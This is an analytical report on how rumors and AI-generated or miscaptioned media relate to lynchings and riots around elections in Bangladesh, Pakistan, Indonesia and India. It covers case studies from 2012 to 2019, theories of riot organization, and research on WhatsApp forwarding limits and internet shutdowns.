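# AI-generated media, rumor and violence around elections in Bangladesh, Pakistan, Indonesia and India

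## How rumors lead to violence, and what AI-generated media can add

False stories have set off lynchings, riots and arson in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Indonesia for generations, often close to an election. All four countries held national elections in the first half of 2024, little more than a year after the chatbot ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request) a mass product. Many people expected the technology to make rumors more dangerous. It is hard to establish whether it did, partly because rumors already led to killings without it.

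On the night of December 18, 2025, eight weeks before Bangladesh's general election, a mob in Mymensingh, in the north, lynched Dipu Chandra Das over a rumor that he had committed blasphemy. Das was a garment worker from a low-caste Hindu community. The mob put his body on a tree on a highway divider and burned it while people filmed. Nayanika Mookherjee, an anthropologist at Durham University, traces the killing to a promotion. Co-workers had paid bribes to advance, but Das was nominated for supervisor instead. They then spread the rumor, and a guard with no authority to protect Das handed him over to the waiting crowd. Das's campaigners asked how he could have posted anything blasphemous with a basic button phone.

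### Rumors, fakes and false captions

A rumor is an unverified claim that spreads from person to person, whether or not it proves true. In October 2026, for example, posts reported communal violence (the South Asian term for violence between religious or ethnic communities), gunfire and deaths in Noida, a city beside Delhi. The police denied the reports and opened a case against the people who had spread them, according to webindia123's *Noida* (2026). In the days around Das's death, when Bangladeshis were furious over the shooting of Sharif Osman Hadi, a popular student leader, Mookherjee heard respected commentators announce that Hadi's killers had fled to India. Investigators were still working on the question, so the claim was a rumor even if it was correct. Violence is rumor-driven when the attackers gathered, or chose their target, because of a claim they had not verified.

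Synthetic media is audio, video or images that generative AI made or altered. In October 2026 Delhi police arrested a man over an AI-generated video of someone in police uniform misbehaving with a woman at a protest against India's Election Commission, according to webindia123's *Delhi* (2026). A deepfake is a kind of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. One example is a 2025 clip of Indonesia's finance minister appearing to call teachers "a burden", which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* discusses.

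People can also make misleading media with older methods that don't use AI. A cheapfake is a deceptive clip or image made by cutting, slowing, splicing or photo editing. For example, the Karachi child-safety film circulated in India without its explanatory ending during the 2018 lynchings over child-kidnapping rumors. Miscaptioned footage is genuine footage presented with a false time, place or identity. In *Video From Nepal Falsely Shared As One of Communal Incident in India*, Anika K (2026) traced a video of a fight to Nepal; people had shared it as the killing of two Muslim men in West Bengal for refusing to chant a Hindu slogan. In Bangladesh, people also often forge photocards, which are graphic news cards in a media outlet's style that are common on Facebook there.

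Many writers use "deepfake" much more loosely. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) lists published uses that range from non-consensual images of people to everything generative AI produces. The study also included interviews with 72 people in India and Taiwan. The fact-checkers and journalists among them had expected mostly hostile forgeries of candidates but saw relatively few. Indian influencers and political consultants were using AI largely to promote and persuade, and often left its use obvious because that lowered their legal risk. A count of "deepfakes" that includes this material is a poor measure of deception and an even poorer measure of violence.

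### From rumor to attack

Most rumors do not lead to attacks, but those that do tend to pass through five steps: a grievance, a claim about a specific threat or insult, something that looks like proof, a call to gather, and police who are absent or slow.

The grievance at Das's factory was envy, made worse by caste. Grievances between communities are usually older and larger. Donald Horowitz, the Duke University scholar who wrote *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), thinks they can lie dormant until an event revives them. *Lethal Ethnic Riots* (2003), a United States Institute of Peace report on Horowitz's findings, describes how people store anger from past incidents and release it all at once over a new one.

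The claim turns that general hostility into a sense of emergency. In Sri Lanka, people heard that a Tamil army was marching south, and in northern Nigeria, that an Ibo army was marching north. Neither army existed. Horowitz found that rumors of aggression by the target group are "nearly universal" before deadly ethnic riots, and that they often describe the kind of thing the crowd is about to do. They let rioters believe they are responding to an attack. A rumor about one person also easily becomes a reason to attack a neighborhood, because people who already hate a group treat one member's act as the act of the whole group.

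Rumors drew on apparent proof long before smartphones. In *Riots, Pogroms, and Genocide in Contemporary India*, the political scientist Paul Brass (2004) describes a dead cow on a roadside that was taken to have been poisoned, a piece of meat in a temple, and riots that began when Hindus marched through Muslim neighborhoods with the bodies of people whom Muslims had allegedly killed. A clip on a phone can serve as the same kind of apparent proof for people who were nowhere near the event.

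Someone then has to bring people together in one place. After a clash in September 2026 over the removal of part of a mosque in Ujjain, in central India, police brought a case over posts that, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), urged people to gather at the site. The posts also compared it to the Babri mosque, which a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992, and police say AI-made images and videos circulated alongside them. Leaders can mobilize people in ways that make violence more or less likely. Brass observed that politicians who wanted a riot sent an armed procession through Muslim streets, while those who did not would sit down outside a magistrate's office, get themselves arrested and go home within a day.

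The last factor is the police, who may matter most. Horowitz argues that rioters judge risk fairly well. They attack in large groups, close to home, when their targets have no protection, and he knew of no case in which more rioters died than people they had targeted. This is the main practical lesson of the USIP report, because a government can make rioting riskier much faster than it can remove hatred.

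### Do riots erupt, or do people organize them?

Scholars agree on most of that sequence but disagree about who drives it. Horowitz sees a riot mainly as the work of a crowd. He argues that theories in which politicians manipulate their followers cannot explain the cruelty, or why so many people volunteer when they could stay at home and let others do the killing. In its summary of his book, the publisher refers to the "surprisingly limited role of deliberate organization". The book compares its 150 riots, from some 50 countries, with about 50 control cases where a riot might have happened but did not, which gives him some protection against the charge of selecting cases to fit his argument.

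Brass thinks this sort of account excuses the guilty. He calls the spontaneous riot a myth that serves both perpetrators and authorities, and argues that towns with repeated Hindu-Muslim riots have an "institutionalized riot system", a standing network whose members have different roles. Scouts report incidents, "rumor mongers" magnify or invent them, and recruiters bring out students and criminals. A "fire tender", who may be a professor, keeps tension alive between riots. A "conversion specialist", usually a local politician, decides whether a tense crowd becomes violent. On this view, people produce rumors deliberately, and are most active before elections, because a riot pushes Hindu and Muslim voters behind opposing parties.

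Wilkinson (2004), in *The Electoral Incentives for Ethnic Violence*, agrees that politicians often plan riots for votes, but gives more importance to whoever commands the police. In his theory, a party that gains when people vote by religion has a reason to provoke violence in a close local race. But in a state with many competing parties, minority voters can decide who governs, and they trade their votes for protection. *The Electoral Incentives for Hindu-Muslim Violence*, a later chapter of the same book, tests the claim about state-level competition on 14 large Indian states from 1961 to 1995 and finds significantly fewer riots where more parties competed.

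The best single test is a study of Gujarat in 2002. A train fire had killed 59 people, mainly Hindu volunteers, and the state government, run by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), immediately called it a "pre-planned terrorist attack" without any investigation. (A railways ministry inquiry later judged the fire accidental, but a court convicted 31 people of conspiracy in 2011.) Mobs then killed about a thousand people, most of them Muslims. *The Political Logic of Ethnic Violence* (Dhattiwala and Biggs, 2012) compared 216 towns and rural areas, including those without killings. Killing was most likely where the BJP faced the closest competition, less likely where it was weakest, and least likely where it was strong. The party's vote then rose most in the districts with the worst violence, and police chiefs from those districts were more likely to be promoted.

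That is hard to reconcile with the view that riots are purely spontaneous, but it does not fully support Brass either. Dhattiwala and Biggs object that studies like his look only at places where riots happened, so nobody can tell whether quiet towns have riot systems too. Brass has a partial answer in Aligarh, a north Indian town that had 23 riots between 1925 and 1995. After new constituency boundaries and migration gave Muslims a two-thirds majority there, riots no longer brought an electoral advantage, and the town had no major riot after 1991. When Brass visited in 2003, though, he found the old network still at work on a dispute over a graveyard. Aligarh is only one town, but the network seems to have survived there after the incentive to riot disappeared.

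Indonesia fits the electoral theory less well. In *Rioting for Representation*, Toha studies the riots around the fall of President Soeharto in 1998. Clashes spread after the 1999 election in Ambon, the worst site of Christian-Muslim fighting, but stopped three months before it in the neighboring district of Maluku Tenggara. Toha argues that local elites whom the old regime had shut out, and insiders afraid of losing their positions, used violence to show that they could not be ignored, and that the violence faded as they gained seats and offices.

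These accounts differ on how much debunking a rumor would help. If crowds turn violent spontaneously, a fast correction might remove their sense of justification. If Brass is right, the people spreading rumors will soon replace a debunked one with another. Police who turn up and act would help under any of these accounts.

### Who runs elections, and where the claims travel

The four countries differ in who controls the police, who runs elections and which platforms people use. India's state governments control the police, while the Election Commission of India, an independent constitutional body, conducts national and state elections, applies a code of conduct to parties, and can move officials and bring in central forces during a campaign. Pakistan also has provincial police, and the Election Commission of Pakistan runs the vote while caretaker governments hold office. In Bangladesh, the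 home ministry controls the police and the Bangladesh Election Commission runs the vote. Indonesia has a single national police force under the president, a General Elections Commission (KPU) that runs the vote, and a separate agency, Bawaslu, that supervises it. WhatsApp is the main private channel in India, Pakistan and Indonesia, where people also use YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Facebook dominates in Bangladesh. TikTok is large in the other three countries but has been banned in India since 2020. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so neither police nor researchers can see how far a clip has spread there.

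### What AI could change

The most obvious change is that AI makes false images easier to produce. CINA Radio's *Haryana Police Arrest 2 For Creating Violent AI Image Of Cop* (2026) reports that in September 2026 police in Haryana, the Indian state next to Delhi, arrested two people who had allegedly used a chatbot and a mobile phone to make a violent picture involving a police officer, which then circulated as a real incident. Someone who miscaptions real footage has to find a clip that roughly fits the story, while someone with an image generator can specify the insult, the street and the uniform.

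AI can also make the false evidence for a rumor more convincing, since most people can no longer tell good synthetic audio or images from real ones. Yet Daepp and colleagues conclude that scale is a greater risk than photorealism. AI lets one person work across many languages and formats, and reword a single message into many versions that neither readers nor software recognize as copies. Both abilities can make a rumor more believable, because listeners may take a voice note in their own dialect for a neighbor's and readers may take thirty differently worded messages for the accounts of thirty witnesses.

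AI also helps people dismiss real evidence as fake. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a wrongdoer gets from the public's knowledge that fakes exist. The Atlantic Council (2024) gives an American example, a viral claim that genuine photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake. Such denials matter more around a riot, because phone footage is often the main evidence against the attackers, or against police who stood by.

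Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* makes a serious case that AI-generated media matters little, because demand limits misinformation far more than supply does. People seek out and share claims that suit what they already think, so a mislabeled old photo is "good enough" and a more polished fake gains little. A fake also has no effect unless it reaches people. The record of 2024 mostly supports this argument. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* found that AI content spread only sporadically, and that even when people badly wanted information, recycled or decontextualized footage met the demand. The evidence for the rumor that led to Das's killing was a button phone.

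Simon and Altay's argument applies only imperfectly to mob violence. They write about elections, where a fake must sway millions of people who have weeks to reconsider, whereas a lynching needs perhaps a few dozen already angry people for an hour. They also concede that synthetic content could have more effect where little other information circulates, as in a town on the night after a killing. Their evidence comes from the 2024 election cycle, and video generation has improved greatly since. Part of their point still holds, because AI adds most by supplying apparent proof of a rumor, and proof is often what a crowd is most willing to do without.

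### Grades of evidence and measures of success

Rumors precede nearly every riot, so finding that a clip circulated around the time of one is only weak evidence that the clip caused it. The violence may instead have led people to share the clip, or the same tension may have produced both. It helps to sort claims about a clip's role into three grades.

- **Circulation:** the clip was spreading before the violence began.
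- **Citation:** participants or investigators name it as a reason.
- **Comparison:** evidence from similar places or times suggests the violence would not have happened without it.

The Ujjain images are cited on the word of police, who had their own reasons to blame social media for a clash over a demolition. Comparisons are rare because they require studying the places that stayed calm too, as Dhattiwala and Biggs did for party competition.

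Responses to rumors can also be judged by their effect on spread, belief or violence. Violence, measured in attacks or deaths, is the outcome that matters. Forwarding limits, WhatsApp's caps on how many chats a user can pass a message to at once, are meant to reduce spread, the number of people a claim reaches. Internet shutdowns, in which governments cut or slow internet, mobile service or particular platforms, have the same aim but are cruder and also block corrections. Fact-checks and tiplines, which are messaging numbers where the public can send suspicious content for checking, are meant to change whether people believe a claim. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next. *Don't Panic Yet*, the longer paper behind Simon and Altay's article, reviews studies in which fact-checks reliably reduced false beliefs but hardly changed political attitudes or voting intentions,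 so they can't be assumed to prevent violence.

Officials and companies most often report their own activity, such as posts removed, people arrested and cases opened. In October 2026 Delhi police asked a platform to take down 11 posts and videos of police action at protests, according to The Siasat Daily's *Delhi Police seeks removal of 'misleading' protest posts* (2026). That number doesn't show how many people had seen them or whether all 11 were false. The number of false items that fact-checkers debunk has the same weakness, since it rises when they hire more staff.

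## Rumor violence before generative AI, 2012 to 2019

In six of the best-known cases of rumor-driven violence in the four countries between 2012 and 2019, the apparent proof was mostly crude, ranging from a forged screenshot to nothing at all.

### A forged screenshot in Ramu

On the evening of September 29, 2012, people in Ramu, a town in southeastern Bangladesh with many Buddhist residents, went to a phone-repair shop to look at a picture on its computer. It appeared to show an image insulting the Quran on the Facebook profile of Uttam Kumar Barua, a young Buddhist deed writer's assistant. People then sent the picture from phone to phone by Bluetooth.

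*A devil's design*, Manik's investigation for the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, concluded with the help of graphics experts that the screenshot was fake. Someone had captured Barua's profile page and pasted the address of a page called "Insult allah" into the browser bar. Many people who came to the shop knew nothing about Facebook and mistook a stored picture for the live page. A government committee found that the image had been on Barua's account since September 18, but according to The Business Standard's *Ramu violence*, the committee could not tell whether Barua or a hacker had put it there, or whether the whole account was fake.

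Odhikar, a Bangladeshi human rights group, reports in *The simultaneous destruction of Buddhist and Hindu temples with flammable substances* that the picture appeared at about 7:30 p.m. and the first procession began at 9 p.m. A local politician from an affiliate of the ruling Awami League led the procession after arguing with Barua by phone. A few thousand men eventually joined in, and they burned 12 temples and about 50 houses that night. Attacks in neighboring areas brought the total to 19 temples and more than 100 houses, according to The Daily Star's *Ramu Mayhem*.

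The attack may have been less spontaneous than its speed suggests. The Daily Star's *Ramu attack was well-planned* reports that the government committee concluded the attack had been planned for at least ten days. The committee based this largely on the gap between September 18 and the riot, and could not identify the planners. The gap alone is weak evidence, but the rioters' supply of gunpowder, diesel and old tires also suggests some preparation.

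The committee thought the police could have contained the crowd early on, but the duty officer had not grasped the danger. The government removed the head of the station, while the national police chief denied any delay, according to *Police were not late to react, claims IGP*. The Daily Star's *In Ramu, kerosene was supplied by one party, trucks by another* reports that a speaker at an event thirteen years later said residents' videos showed officers standing near the temples as attackers walked past and set the buildings alight. Barua disappeared on the night of the attack, and seven years later his wife had still heard nothing from him. Police made him the main accused in eight cases. When Dev (2026) returned for *14 years after Ramu communal violence, burned temples stand again*, the temples had been rebuilt, but Buddhist residents still complained that they had seen no justice.

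Other Bangladeshi crowds attacked minorities over Facebook posts in 2013, 2016 and 2017, according to The Daily Star's *Communal Attacks Over FB Posts*. The man accused in 2016 was a fisherman.

### An old lynching in Muzaffarnagar

On August 27, 2013, a quarrel in the village of Kawal, in the Muzaffarnagar district of Uttar Pradesh in north India, left three young men dead. Shahnawaz was Muslim, and Sachin and Gaurav were Hindus from the Jat farming caste. Sangeet Som, a BJP member of the state assembly, then uploaded a video of a mob killing two young men and presented them as Sachin and Gaurav. The video was unedited footage of a lynching in Sialkot, Pakistan, three years earlier.

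A second false rumor circulated with it, that Shahnawaz had harassed Sachin's sister and the two Jats had died defending her honor. *Wages of Communal Violence in Muzaffarnagar and Shamli* (Communalism Watch, 2016) reports that the sister said on television that she did not know Shahnawaz, but most newspapers and channels repeated the story anyway. New Age Islam reports that the dead men's family had not mentioned harassment in its police complaint.

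This time about ten days passed between the killings and the mass violence. Jats held a huge public meeting, and afterward Hindu mobs burned the homes of their Muslim neighbors. India TV's *Intelligence failure led to Muzaffarnagar riots* reports that a judicial commission counted 62 dead. Official figures on sbcltr.in put the number of displaced people above 40,000. The commission blamed an intelligence failure and laxity by two senior police officials.

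Police opened a case over the video against Som and 229 others. In the commission's view, the constitution allowed no other penal action against them, according to Firstpost's *Intelligence failure led to the 2013 Muzaffarnagar riots, finds judicial panel*. Communalism Watch records that a special investigation team closed the case in 2021.

Investigators cite the Sialkot video as a provocation, which is the middle grade of evidence. But three people really were killed in Kawal, and a crowd seeking to avenge two of them may have turned violent without the video.

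### Thirty seconds of a speech in Jakarta

In September 2016, Jakarta's governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, known as Ahok, was seeking re-election. He is a Christian of Chinese descent, and some clerics hold that a verse of the Quran, Al Maidah 51, forbids Muslims to choose a non-Muslim leader. That month, he told about 100 people, mostly fishermen, on the islands off the city's coast that they didn't have to vote for him if people had misled them with that verse.

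On October 6 Buni Yani posted about 30 seconds of the speech on Facebook, from a recording that ran for an hour and 48 minutes. His caption omitted the word "pakai" ("use"), which made Ahok seem to say that the verse itself deceived people (Indonesia at Melbourne, *Why is Ahok in prison?*). Yani denied having cut the video (Republika, 2016), and his lawyers argued that the caption was a summary mixed with opinion (The Jakarta Post, *Accompanying text of Ahok video not intended as transcript*, 2016). A court convicted him of altering electronic information and sentenced him to 18 months. The judges found that editing had removed some of Ahok's key words (Firdaus, 2017, *Indonesia*). But police had found no cuts or additions in the footage they used as evidence against the governor.

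Most of those at the speech told the court they had not paid much attention. They noticed no blasphemy until they heard about the scandal and looked the speech up on YouTube.

The violence came four weeks after the post. In the meantime, the national council of Islamic scholars declared that calling the verse a lie defamed the Quran, and a coalition formed to demand Ahok's imprisonment. On November 4, an estimated 50,000 to 150,000 people marched peacefully until evening, when some of them attacked police, burned vehicles and looted shops. One man died, apparently of an asthma attack, and 79 officers were injured, according to Coconuts' *One police officer dead, 79 injured after Nov 4 protest*. Police arrested ten suspected instigators and later that month named Ahok a blasphemy suspect.

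Ahok lost the runoff in April 2017, and in May a court sentenced him to two years for blasphemy. The Jakarta Post's *Judges set aside edited video in Ahok's trial* (2017) reports that the judges declined to use Yani's version of the video, although Ahok's lawyers wanted them to see it. The thirty-second video led to mass protests, a criminal case and one riot, which was probably the least important of the three.

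### Mashal Khan and the missing posts

On April 13, 2017, students at Abdul Wali Khan University in Mardan, in northwest Pakistan, beat and shot to death Mashal Khan, a 23-year-old journalism student there, because of a rumor that he had published blasphemy on Facebook. Dawn reported that a 13-member team of investigators found no direct or indirect evidence that he had.

The investigators also concluded that students had organized the killing a month in advance, according to RFE/RL. Dawn's *Mashal murder case* reports their finding that a student leader and the head of the university's employees had allegedly planned it. The Hindu describes the motive as political, saying the university administration and student leaders wanted to get rid of Khan. This resembles Brass's account of people who produce rumors on purpose, though it happened on a campus and without a riot.

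The only media that mattered in the Mashal Khan case was a genuine phone video of his killing. It caused an outcry, and police then made hundreds of arrests. In February 2018 a court sentenced the gunman to death and five others to life in prison, convicted 25 of lesser offenses and acquitted 26, according to Global Voices' *Mashal Khan Case Verdict Highlights Pakistan's Blasphemy and Impunity Problem* (2018). No other case in this section ended with so many convictions. The liar's dividend, which lets people dismiss real footage as fake, could weaken evidence like this video.

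### The child-safety film from Karachi

In 2016 the advertising agency Spectrum Y&R made a short film for Roshni Helpline, a charity for missing children in Karachi, Pakistan. It looks like security-camera footage. Two men on a motorcycle snatch a small boy from the street and ride off, then come back, put him down and hold up a sign warning that it takes only a moment to kidnap a child in Karachi. A BBC correspondent told The Hindu that the actors were mainly the agency's own employees.

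The film ran for 58 seconds, but the version that spread in Tamil Nadu and Bengaluru, in southern India, ran for 28, according to The News Minute. *Pakistani Ad Agency Behind Child Kidnapping Video Breaks Its Silence* (Rebelo, 2018) describes the shorter version as ending when the men ride away with the boy. Cutting the ending was enough to make a warning look like footage of a real kidnapping, and people shared the clip with messages placing the kidnapping in India.

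The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced the clip and described its missing half in *Child kidnapping rumours in India being spread with Syria image, Pak video* (May 2017). Fourteen months after that article appeared online, the clip was still the most widely shared of three videos that police connected to the killing of five men in Maharashtra, in western India, according to HuffPost India's *Fake WhatsApp Forwards That Led To Maharashtra Lynchings* (2018). Another of the videos showed children who had died in a nerve-gas attack in Syria, with a message blaming organ harvesters.

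Banaji and Bhat, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, studied why such messages moved people to violence. With a research grant from WhatsApp, they held interviews and focus groups in four Indian states in 2019 and collected examples of the messages. A typical one showed the bodies of small children, partly covered by sheets. A voice said that a gang had taken their organs in another state, that people had recently seen the gang nearby, and that everyone should share the warning to keep children safe. The script was nearly the same in each regional language.

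The wording of these messages helps explain why strangers became targets. Rumors about slaughtered cows cast suspicion on Muslims and Dalits (the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy), but the kidnapping messages described an outsider without naming a community. Anyone whom nobody recognized would fit that description, and the victims included men and women of every religion and several social classes. People also judged a message mainly by who had sent it, usually a relative or neighbor, whereas a stranger had nobody to vouch for him.

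The pictures also seemed to prove that the police had failed and that ordinary people had to protect the children, and some users thought it was their civic duty to threaten or attack outsiders they found suspicious. Others wanted to be known for being first with local news. Poor parents, who already worked all day to survive, saw a threat to their children as one more injustice.

On July 1, 2018, five men from a nomadic community that lives partly by begging came to the village of Rainpada in Maharashtra on market day. They matched the description of the rumored child kidnappers, and one of them reportedly spoke to a child. A crowd shut them in the village council's office and beat them to death. The kidnapping video had circulated for more than a year, but the crowd killed the men less than a day after first suspecting them.

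Estimates of the death toll vary. *Child kidnapping rumours fuelled in Madhya Pradesh with unrelated videos and images* (Chatterjee, 2019) counts more than 30 dead since 2017 and reports that police found no evidence that any victim was a kidnapper. Banaji and Bhat count nearly 50 dead in 11 states. They write that in several cases mobs kept beating people after the police had arrived. In Assam, in the northeast, the army had to rescue three priests from a crowd in July 2018, according to DW's *Lynchings fueled by WhatsApp rumors sweep India*. In Malegaon, in Maharashtra, police arrested 16 people for trying to kill five suspected kidnappers. Police forces also began campaigns in villages, and WhatsApp started to limit forwarding in July 2018.

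Police cited the videos as a cause, which meets the second grade of evidence, but nobody has compared villages where killings happened with the many others where people must have seen the same clip and done nothing. Banaji and Bhat think observers have overrated the role of the technology and underrated television, politicians' speeches and local conditions. WhatsApp funded their research, but they also say the company has a responsibility to do far more. One young man told them he usually watched a few seconds of a video before forwarding it. Even the complete Karachi film would probably have frightened viewers like him, because they would have stopped watching before the sign appeared.

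### Heads for a bridge

Bangladesh had a similar panic in July 2019, based on even less evidence. People said on Facebook and in the street that the builders of the Padma Bridge, the country's biggest construction project, needed human heads, and that gangs were kidnapping children to supply them. The bridge's managers denied it, but killings followed within weeks. On July 20 a crowd at a school in Dhaka, the capital, beat to death Taslima Begum Renu, a mother who had come to ask about admission for her child. Police attributed eight deaths to the rumor and said that none of the dead had kidnapped anyone. They also had dozens of Facebook pages and YouTube channels shut down. As in India, most of the people accused of kidnapping were strangers to their accusers.

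### What Indians forwarded before the 2019 election

*Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020) gives the best measurement from before generative AI of how common each kind of false proof was. Garimella and Eckles joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics and collected everything posted from October 2018 to June 2019, a period that included the national election. The posts included 1.6 million images. Three journalists labeled 2,500 of these, the 2,000 most shared plus 500 chosen at random, with access to the surrounding chat and a reverse image search.

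After weighting the sample to represent all sharing, Garimella and Eckles estimated that about 13% of shared images were known misinformation. Roughly 10% were obviously false to the journalists, and fact-checkers had already debunked another 3%. The 13% is closer to a minimum than a full estimate of false images, because the journalists could not judge about 42% of shares without more work.

Three types made up over 70% of the false images:

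- **Old images out of context**, about 34%. These are the still-image version of the Muzaffarnagar video.
- **Memes with invented quotes or statistics**, about 30%.
- **Photoshopped images**, about 10%. The Ramu screenshot would belong here.

The most common trick required no skill. Misinformation peaked before the campaign, during the military crisis between India and Pakistan in February and March 2019. Members shared more than 2,000 false images on the worst day of the crisis, compared with roughly 800 a day during the campaign. Both figures cover only images that the researchers had identified, a small fraction of the total.

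The sample has limits. About 24% of the groups belonged to the BJP or its unofficial supporters, and only 5% to the Congress party, its main rival. Public political groups may also be very different from the family and village chats through which the kidnapping rumors spread. The study measures sharing and has no data on belief or violence.

Garimella and Eckles suggested a simple defense against the largest category, a shared database of old and debunked images that software could search for matches. It would have worked on the footage of the Sialkot lynching and on the Karachi film, because both had originals to find. A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match, which is the clearest way AI weakens the defenses that existed in 2019.

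### Which cases were election violence

Jakarta was. Ahok was a candidate, the dispute concerned whether Muslims could vote for him, and the riot took place during the campaign. (The city's riots of May 2019, after a presidential election, had a different trigger.)

Muzaffarnagar is harder to classify. The riots came about eight months before India's national election. A politician from the BJP, then the main opposition party, uploaded the video, and the party went on to win 71 of the state's 80 seats. These facts fit the electoral theories of Brass and Wilkinson, but they do not show that anyone planned the riots for votes. The BJP also did well across north India that year, including in places without riots. The evidence supports little more than calling the riots pre-election violence with a plausible electoral motive.

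The other four were not election violence. The committee on Ramu listed embarrassing the government among the possible motives, but the next national vote was more than a year away. Khan's killers were settling a campus dispute. The child-kidnapping and bridge rumors served no party and led to killings in years with and without a national vote. Many of the Indian deaths fell within the year before the 2019 election, so counting every rumor killing in that period as election violence would have included dozens of deaths unrelated to the campaign.

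## Forwarding limits and internet shutdowns, from 2018

Forwarding limits and internet shutdowns do not depend on what a message contains, so they also affect newly generated pictures, which image matching fails to catch. They slow true and false messages alike. Researchers know a fair amount about how forwarding limits affect the spread of messages and almost nothing about how they affect violence. Several studies of shutdowns do count riots or attacks, but they give little support to officials' case for ordering shutdowns.

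### How WhatsApp's limits work

WhatsApp announced its first forwarding limits on July 19, 2018, less than three weeks after a crowd killed five men in Rainpada. According to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), users in India could forward a message to only five chats at once, and the company removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos there. DW reported that in January 2019 WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to the rest of the world, where the limit had been 20.

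WhatsApp's next two limits applied to messages that had already been forwarded. In April 2020 it limited users to forwarding a "highly forwarded" message, one that had passed through at least five forwards, to one chat at a time. Since May 2022 users have been able to forward any message labeled "forwarded" to only one group at a time, according to the company's answers in Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*.

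WhatsApp cannot read the messages, so it counts how often they are forwarded. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app, explains in *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* that each message carries a hidden counter, which goes up by one every time someone forwards it. At five, the recipient sees a double arrow and the stricter limit applies. The counter holds no names, so nobody can use it to trace who started a rumor.

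This design has two weaknesses. The counter measures the length of a forwarding chain rather than the size of the audience, so a clip that one person forwards to five groups of 200 people has a count of one but about a thousand recipients. The count is also attached to the message rather than its content, so it restarts at zero when someone saves an image and sends it as a new message, or has a chatbot reword a text thirty times and sends each version.

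### The company's 70% figure

WhatsApp told Mozilla that the five-chat limit reduced forwarding by more than 25%, and that the 2020 limit reduced highly forwarded messages by more than 70%. The second number is older than it sounds. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) shows that the company announced it about two weeks after the change, and a spokesperson was still using it five years later, in Vaid (2025), *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?*

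A large fall is plausible, since the rule directly limits the forwarding that WhatsApp counts. But a picture sent afresh instead of forwarded avoids both the limit and the count. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, analyzed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily get around the limits. In these groups, 59% of the copies of content that WhatsApp had flagged as viral lacked the flag. The spread of viral content therefore probably fell by less than 70%, though nobody outside the company can say how much less.

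The limits also do not change the proportion of viral messages that are false. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) persuaded 31 men in a village in Jharkhand, an eastern Indian state with frequent mob violence, to donate the "forwarded many times" messages from their private groups in mid-2023. More than a quarter of the 604 messages were misinformation, much of it mixed with hate speech and religion. Among 177 such messages from Indonesian students in 2024, the share was 30%. Both samples are small, and the Indian one includes no Muslims, but they come from the family, village and student groups that studies of public political groups miss.

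### Why a cap slows a message but may not stop it

A simple calculation shows the effect of a forwarding cap. Suppose every group has 33 members, the median in the Jharkhand sample, and no groups overlap. Suppose also that 1 in 100 recipients forwards a message once, to as many groups as the app allows.

| Groups per forward | People each forwarder reaches | New forwarders among them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
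| 20 | 640 | 6.4 | Reaches 100,000 people in 4 rounds |
| 5 | 160 | 1.6 | Reaches 100,000 people in 13 rounds |
| 1 | 32 | 0.32 | Dies out after about 47 people |

The message keeps spreading as long as each forwarder produces, on average, more than one new forwarder. Cutting the cap from 20 to five triples the number of rounds but does not push the average below one. A cap of one does, but only because so few recipients forward this message. If 4 in 100 did, the average would again exceed one (32 × 0.04 = 1.28), and a warning that kidnappers are in the next village could easily be forwarded that often.

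The cap also applies to each act of forwarding, not to each person, so a user who forwards a message five times regains the reach shown in the second row of the table. Group size matters as much. In 2022, the year of the one-group rule, WhatsApp raised the maximum from 256 members to 1,024, so a single forward into a full group now reaches almost as many people as five did before.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) ran a much more realistic version of this calculation. They collected posts from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around each country's election, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They modeled a message's spread as an infection. A user is "susceptible" before seeing the message, "exposed" once it arrives in one of their groups, and "infected" once they share it. The researchers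 started the simulation with one random user and compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

Lower forwarding caps slowed the spread by about a factor of ten, but a highly viral message still reached nearly the whole network eventually. A message's final reach depended on how long people stayed interested in it, and one that lost their attention early never got far.

The delay may be too short to matter in India. In a simulation based on the actual gaps between posts in Indian groups, a message under the five-chat cap reached 60% of users in 200 minutes. Some of that speed came from automated posting, which was more common in the Indian groups. In Indonesia, a message took more than two weeks to reach 80%. In Ramu in 2012, the first procession began about 90 minutes after the forged screenshot appeared. A delay of hours helps only if police or local leaders act in that time.

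The simulation leaves out private chats and predates the 2020 and 2022 rules, which are stricter than anything it tested. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked WhatsApp in 2024 to go further by making users pause before forwarding messages during elections. WhatsApp refused, arguing that this would mostly obstruct harmless messages and that adjusting the app for one country at a time would be hard when more than 60 were voting. The first objection is reasonable, but the second is weaker because WhatsApp had already changed the app specifically for India in 2018.

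### Experiments that took the media away

Ventura and colleagues, including researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), tested what happens when people see less media on WhatsApp. In the three weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, they paid randomly chosen users to turn off automatic downloads of images, audio and video and not to open any. More than 700 people took part in the experiment. Afterward, the researchers showed participants eight headlines, four true and four false, and asked which ones they had seen and which they believed.

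CSMaP's *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps...* reports that the people without media remembered fewer of the false rumors, by 0.38 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They also remembered fewer true stories, though that drop was much smaller. On average they were no better at telling true from false, and they were just as polarized. People who normally received political content several times a day got better at spotting rumors, while those who rarely received any got worse.

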